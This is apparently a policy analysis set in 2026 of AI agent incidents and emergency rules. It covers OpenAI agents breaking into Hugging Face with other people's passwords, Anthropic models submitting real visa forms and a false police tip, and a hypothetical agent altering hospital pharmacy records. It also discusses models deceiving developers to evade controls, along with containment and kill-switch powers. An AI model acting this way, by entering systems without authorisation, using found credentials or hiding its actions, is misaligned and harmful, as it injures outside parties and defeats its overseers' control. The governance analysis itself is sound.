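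The same November announcement brought the system closer to a circuit breaker. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Internet contact suits a short automatic halt because it is a crude trigger that is easy to check. The 35-second cutoff is much faster than the ten days it took in July to find every running version of one model, provided staff know where all the versions are.

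### Late notice, and a company reviewing itself

Hugging Face had been investigating a break-in for days before OpenAI told it who was responsible, and it then had to press for details. On 23 July, Greg Brockman avoided reporters' questions about the incident, saying the investigation was still going on. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

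Other victims waited longer to be notified. A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI said its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the break-in, and a few more in other evaluations, and that it was still notifying the services' owners. The incidents involving government websites became known only in late September, although they had happened in the summer. Whatever the law required, people whose passwords an agent has used need to know quickly, without waiting for a finished report, so that they can change them.

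OpenAI's reply is partly that it did not know. Its responders connected the two investigations on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and went public the next, which is fast. This explains the last two days but not the weeks before, when staff had seen agents reaching the internet and had not checked where they went. The company also said it needed a full review before publishing details, which it did 36 days after the first disclosure. The published account is unusually detailed for a company describing its own failure, and includes the advice of 27 June, which nobody outside the company could have discovered.

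In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first announcement, published in July, publicity first and an apology second. His criticism has some merit, since the post dwelt on the models' capabilities, described state-of-the-art hacking ability and invited security teams to apply for access. The August documents are more contrite, but they differ on the central admission. The shorter post states that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report uses "could have".

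OpenAI brought in outsiders. CrowdStrike, a security firm, checked key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August. This answers much of the complaint that OpenAI was judging itself on what the agents did and why, but not the complaint about the company's decisions. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its own procedures for detecting and escalating trouble, which left the company to examine why a warning from May had not reached the people who needed it in July. Moreover, CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. An aviation investigator, by contrast, would interview the on-call staff of 27 June and the leaders of 5 July, without blaming them, and publish what each had known.

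### Holding a decision that costs money

OpenAI probably sacrificed less in the first pause than it appears. The company wrote of great cost and delays to its research, and it moved staff and computing power to safety work. But Altman said OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. GPT-6 Astra was on sale within five weeks of the finding that it might have critical hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI gave up some speed on future products while its current ones kept earning money.

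The second round of pauses did more commercial harm, mainly because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a release hurts a company immediately, since customers and salespeople are expecting it and rivals have something new to sell. The stated reason was also the most specific of all, that the model had fallen short of a standard in testing. OpenAI released a successor about a month after the planned date, so the decision delayed its releases but did not lose it a generation of models. In its November announcement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

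The September pause may show that the August one had failed, but the incidents on government sites happened during the summer, and some may have come before the August rules took effect. It is safer to infer that OpenAI's first review had not found everything its agents had done, or had not led the company to disclose it all. Pausing again was more embarrassing for OpenAI than financially damaging, and the company did so within hours.

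OpenAI was also under less pressure to restart than it might have been. Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, but two weeks later it stopped some training itself, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. With its closest competitor also slowing down, OpenAI risked less by waiting. Both companies were heading for a stock market listing, which gave them commercial reasons to look careful. Altman made a similar point in September, saying that the shift towards safety would have downsides but was worth it to keep people confident in American AI companies (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

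The pauses may be sincere, but they show only what OpenAI does when caution and its commercial interest roughly align. OpenAI's board faced the opposite situation in November 2023, when staff, investors and the company's largest supplier all wanted it to reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman. In 2026 nobody with that kind of power is known to have demanded that training restart. The pauses are even harder to judge because the tests for ending them are vague. A company that has promised to resume when it is confident can restart on any day and say that it has become confident, without visibly breaking its promise.

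OpenAI doubts that it could do this alone for long. It argued that a laboratory that holds back by itself can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. By 1 December OpenAI was proposing shared rules that would require every leading developer to show that its safeguards work before pushing its systems past agreed limits. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would lie or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

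## What the AI emergency rules of late 2026 would do in the first 72 hours

When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, no American law clearly required it to tell anyone. By December, the White House had told developers to report such incidents, and New York and Illinois were about to join California in requiring reports of the worst ones. Congress was considering bills that would let officials halt a model. These rules differ in what counts as an incident and when the clock starts, so it helps to apply them all to one case.

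Suppose an alarm goes off at a California developer at six in the evening on Friday 15 January 2027. The company has been testing an agent on software repairs. The agent found a password in a public file, used it to enter the pharmacy system of a Chicago hospital, and rewrote 30 stock records it took to be wrong. Nobody had told it to access the hospital's systems. Staff end the test within minutes, but 400 customers, including 60 hospitals, use the same model, which is also sold in Europe. Nobody at the company knows whether a patient has received the wrong medicine.

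| Rule | When the developer must report | Applies if no patient comes to harm? | Applies if a patient is injured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House task force | Immediately, through a process still under design | Yes | Yes |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not | Yes |
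| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not | Yes |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably | Yes |

### Hour 1: Friday, seven in the evening

No legal deadline has passed in the United States or Europe. The closest thing to an immediate duty comes from the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In October 2026 it announced that developers must disclose incidents involving their models at once and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Congress has passed no law to support the demand, but the developer would probably comply because officials showed in June that they could take its products off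 the market.

Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for such incidents that same month. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the NSA; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and so compromises the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the hospital case qualifies on Friday evening, before anybody knows about the patients.

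If a stranger had planted instructions in the public file to lure agents into the hospital, the practices would treat the stranger as the primary cause and the event as an ordinary cyberattack. Staff may not know for days whether this happened. The advice to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter and reconstruct what the agent did is useful either way, so the developer can start before it has classified the event.

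The hospital needs the news most urgently, because only its pharmacists can compare the altered records with what patients received. But the state laws direct reports to officials, so a developer could meet every deadline while the pharmacists knew nothing. In one real case, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that its agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

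The developer can suspend the model for all 400 customers without a government order. If it refuses, no American official has a legal power designed for this situation. The Commerce Department could send another letter like the one that shut down Claude Fable 5, but that letter relied on export law, which covers what foreigners receive, and the people in danger here are patients in Chicago.

The European Commission has a clearer power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce such a request with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Article 93 has no fast procedure for emergencies and no expiry date, so it is better suited to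 a dispute lasting months than to the first 72 hours of a crisis.

China's rules work faster but put the duty to report on the network operator. The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, covers AI security, and Chinese emergency law sorts events into four grades of severity. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical networks one hour to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident, and other operators four hours. A Chinese hospital might therefore have to report before the developer had told it what caused the problem. The reporting threshold depends largely on the scale of the damage, however, so thirty altered stock records might fall below it.

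### Hour 24: Saturday, six in the evening

California's law, enacted on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), covers only what it calls critical safety incidents. A developer's loss of control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the pharmacists have checked all 30 records and no patient received the wrong drug, the developer probably has nothing to report.

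Suppose instead that at three on Saturday afternoon a nurse finds that a patient received a double dose because of an altered record, and tells the developer. The developer must now report the incident. If other wrong records might still hurt people, it has 24 hours from that discovery, until three on Sunday. If the danger has passed, it has 15 days, until 31 January. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

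In this case the clock starts at the injury, 21 hours after the alarm. That is a poor arrangement because neither the developer, with its logs, nor the hospital, with its patients, can see the whole event alone. If the clock started at the login, officials could put the two in touch while the pharmacists could still catch the mistake.

Even if nobody is injured, SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Gomez and colleagues found this to be the only part of the law that works before harm occurs. It would apply if the agent had edited its own log to hide the login, but the developer would have to judge for itself whether the risk of catastrophe had risen.

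Europe's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show how they comply with the AI Act. The code gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health. The pharmacy can go back to paper records for the weekend, so the disruption is unlikely to be irreversible. The five-day deadline is the most likely to apply, and it would expire at six on Wednesday evening. The code also asks for regular updates and a final report after the incident, so a company can send a first notice with few details and correct it later.

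### Hour 72: Monday, six in the evening

Monday 18 January is Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a US public holiday. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for reports. Fischer and Presta write that both states define an incident essentially as California does, so the developer would again have nothing to report if no patient had come to harm. If the 72 hours run from the discovery of the patient's injury, the reports are due at three on Tuesday.

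The reports may lead to fines later, but the three state laws do not let officials halt the model. They cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the description of AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). On Monday evening, a manager at the company that sells the agent still decides whether 60 hospitals keep using it.

Nobody outside the company has to review that manager's decision within 72 hours, either. The federal practices call for a root-cause analysis and an after-action report, but the developer prepares both. The EU's AI Office can open an investigation, but it has no deadline for finishing one. If the hospital were in Lyon and the agent had exposed patients' data, European privacy law would require the hospital to notify the French authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, but it could do so only after someone had told it about the agent.

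### Two incidents that tested the reporting rules

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest real test of SB 53. California officials said it did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Nobody had died or been injured. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states use.

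If an AI agent breaks into a computer and injures nobody, the incident can fall outside both the laws on AI catastrophes and US computer-crime law. Computer-crime law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear who that person is when an agent acts by itself. Defenders of the threshold could still say that a law about catastrophes should not require paperwork for such a break-in, which may be a matter for the police.

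Europe got further, even though its rule was equally uncertain. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably also leaves out the breach, and the Commission guidance that does include cybersecurity breaches is not binding. OpenAI may have reported because it was unsure whether it had to, and because the AI Office can restrict its models. If so, the office's power matters more than the wording of its deadline.

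The other test concerns Anthropic, which in October 2026 disclosed several things its models had done without instruction during testing. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer writes that Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

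Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months.

A 72-hour deadline would barely have shortened that delay. Suppose the model sent the tip on 20 July, and Anthropic found it on 25 September and told the police on 5 October. These dates are invented but fit the known months. Anthropic would have taken 67 days to find the tip and another ten to report it. A deadline of 72 hours from detection would have cut seven of those 77 days. To cut the rest, Anthropic would have needed to notice sooner, but a law that starts the clock at discovery gives companies no reason to look harder and may even favour those that look less.

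Regulators could correct this by requiring monitoring of the kind OpenAI adopted in August, as well as reporting. A regulator could ask each developer to publish its average time to detect the incidents it reports. The companies that look hardest would have embarrassing averages at first, because they would find more old incidents. The regulator would therefore need to judge the trend over several years and not act on a single bad result.

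Public reports are also incomplete. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Nobody knows how many incidents the existing laws have missed, because nobody has a complete list.

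### Which incidents officials should hear about

Gomez and colleagues tried in April 2026 to write a better test. Their flowchart of eight criteria sorts incidents into "escalate", where governments need to coordinate across borders; "alert", where they should share information; and "discard". Staff first ask whether AI helped to cause the event. Three kinds of incident then go straight to escalation even if no harm has appeared: help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. The remaining criteria cover patterns across incidents, the severity and reversibility of harm, its spread across borders, and near misses.

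The result in the hospital case depends on what counts as losing control of the agent. If the developer has lost control, the framework escalates the case at hour 1. If staff could stop the agent at any time, as they did on Friday, the case continues through the flowchart and probably ends as an alert, because it was a near miss that revealed a fault affecting other hospitals. Either way, officials receive a warning on the first evening, which they would not under the state laws. The alert is the more sensible result, because international coordination over one pharmacy in Chicago would be excessive.

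The researchers who designed the framework tested it on ten incidents. They classified five for escalation and two for an alert, and discarded three. The alerts were for a security hole in a platform for AI agents and an autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. The test helps show where the criteria break down, but the researchers also chose the incidents, and an independent group might have classified some of them differently.

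Their most useful finding for the state laws is about small harms that add up. SB 53 counts an event as a catastrophe if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake in all 60 hospitals over one weekend and seriously injures one patient in each. One fault caused all 60 injuries, but they pass the threshold only if they are counted as a single incident.

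Europe's rules for banks show how to avoid this. They require firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause, and they set several lower thresholds, such as more than 10% of users affected, an interruption of over 24 hours, or a loss of more than €100,000. The loss threshold is about one ten-thousandth of California's. A low threshold makes more sense for a report, which takes some staff time, than for an order to stop selling a product, so a law that defines catastrophe the same way for both will set the threshold badly for one of them.

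GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations. Two would bring the hospital case under the law in every state by extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The brief also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to identify whose agent took an action, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Identification matters in the first hours because the Chicago hospital could otherwise spend its whole weekend searching for an unknown intruder, as Hugging Face did in July.

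The recommendation most open to dispute is a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report candidly and early. Hoefer explains that a useful report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is exactly what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Without protection, the developer's lawyers will spend Friday evening cutting the report down, but too much protection could let a company avoid all liability by reporting its failures on time. A compromise would stop officials from using the report itself as evidence for fines, while leaving the injured patient free to sue over the dose.

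Rehearsals would reveal some of these problems, but published accounts of AI exercises are scarce. SecurityWeek described CISA's first, held in 2024 at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry practised sharing information, tested their response procedures and looked for improvements. The exercise focused on incidents that threaten the security of an AI system or of systems connected to it. In the hospital case the AI system itself causes the trouble, and participants would need to decide whether to stop a product that nobody has attacked, a decision that CISA's aims did not include.

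### Who could order a halt under the bills

Several proposals would give officials the power that they lack on Friday evening.

| Proposal | When officials could act | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 outline | A "serious and immediate danger" | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Before release, because each advanced model needs approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
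| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | A risk of catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security |
| California's recommendations, November 2026 | An emergency | The state |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Federal government |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the procedure step by step.

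The Commerce Secretary could first issue a provisional order after preliminarily determining that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Either order could restrict the model's development and internal use as well as its sale. It would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to lift it once the company met those conditions or the risk passed.

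If the Secretary signed on Saturday 16 January, the provisional order would lapse on 2 March. A final order starting that day would last until 31 May. The company could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

The Secretary might not be able to sign. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The agent's behaviour is the kind the bill covers, because it entered a computer system without human oversight, but thirty records in one pharmacy are too few to meet the threshold. The Secretary would have to argue that the agent could do the same in many hospitals at once, and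 the company's lawyers could easily reply that this would not be a "single incident".

The formula from the password case gives a much lower threshold for acting here. Suppose cutting the agent off from the 60 hospitals costs $200,000 a day and another incident would do $20 million of harm. Cutting it off is worthwhile if the chance of another incident that day is above 0.2/(0.2 + 20), or about 1%. The harm is one-fiftieth of what the bill requires, so the decision would stay with the developer, which would bear the cost of the cutoff but only part of the harm.

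The bill would also require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain an independent verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. If the organisation determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. That period would start at the determination, so the referral could arrive well after Monday evening.

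Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, but the new one leaves stronger state laws in place. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog article, reports that the revision would also add civil penalties for near misses. If that means fines for failing to report a near miss, it would help. If companies could be fined for the near miss itself, they would have a strong reason not to report it, the opposite of what GovAI's safe harbour aims for.

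The SAFE AI Act comes from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Jacobs describes its power to stop dangerous models as "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so an official might learn of the hospital case on Friday evening without waiting for a report. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three main bills, but say its biggest problem is that the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, then until September 2028 the Secretary could halt a model without most of the standards and evaluations meant to inform that decision.

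Targeted News Service reported that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would do little about the hospital's agent, because the fault appeared in a model already on sale. However, Hashim and colleagues write that all three bills would also let the government block dangerous models.

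The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The other rules mostly take this ability for granted. OpenAI needed ten days in July to find every running version of one model, so it could not have obeyed an order to shut them all down the same day. The Department of Homeland Security would issue orders under the Act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act unchanged, it would have to settle which department was in charge, because the July text of the FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only federal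 way to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

California may move first. Its recommendations of 18 November call for state safety standards, independent testing, verified containment plans, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI reports that the governor-elect promised to work on them with the legislature from January. On 7 December lawmakers introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary ban on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Neither the recommendations nor the package could plausibly be law by 15 January. Bureau of AI objects that an "emergency" and a "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, so whoever holds the power will have to decide during the crisis what evidence is enough.

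### Whether officials would abuse the power

The main objection to these bills is that a government with the power to stop a dangerous model could also use it against a company that has displeased it. Even honest use of the power can do harm. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which a group of senators wrote in August, discusses what happens when officials can restrict a leading American model at any time, without notice and on unpublished criteria. It predicts that developers will delay releases, customers will keep American models out of critical work, allies will doubt that they can rely on them, and Chinese developers, whose models are cheap and easy to deploy, will gain. Hospital managers who remember June 2026 have good reason to worry about sudden restrictions.

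One argument for the bills is that officials already block AI releases, with fewer limits than any of the bills would impose. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal AI regulation, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR's licensing regime as a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, voting the bills down would leave officials with this power and no written limits on it.

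The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have improved on the order against Anthropic. Lutnick would have had to state the conditions for lifting the order at the start, justify it at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one, and send it to Congress. He would also have needed a finding of catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to reach if other models could find the same flaws. But the Act's time limit would not have shortened the halt. The models were offline for 18 days, and a provisional order could last 45, so the government could have kept them offline just as long on a preliminary determination.

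The clause that makes the procedure exclusive covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A later Secretary could give the same reason and avoid the hearing, the conditions and the expiry date. Opponents of the bills are right that a new statute does not by itself remove the old powers. Congress would also have to amend export law.

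Anthropic's draft bill tries to prevent abuse in another way, by raising the threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers may pay, would report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The draft would override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected policies the company had advocated since June.

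Supporters of stricter regulation reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

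The two sides disagree mostly about which mistake is worse. A high threshold protects companies from a hostile Secretary, and the company that wrote this threshold had just been subject to a hostile order. But it also leaves the Chicago hospital relying on the developer's judgement. The law could reduce the conflict by treating short and long orders differently. An order that only cuts an agent off from hospitals for three days could have a low threshold, because it gives a hostile official little to bargain with. A ban on the whole model for 45 or 90 days would need the high threshold.

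The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary who signed an order also decide whether the finding used to renew it was "fresh". Congress could require the independent verifier, which already has access to the model, to state in writing before each renewal whether the risk remains. The Secretary could still overrule the verifier, but a court reviewing the order would have both opinions.
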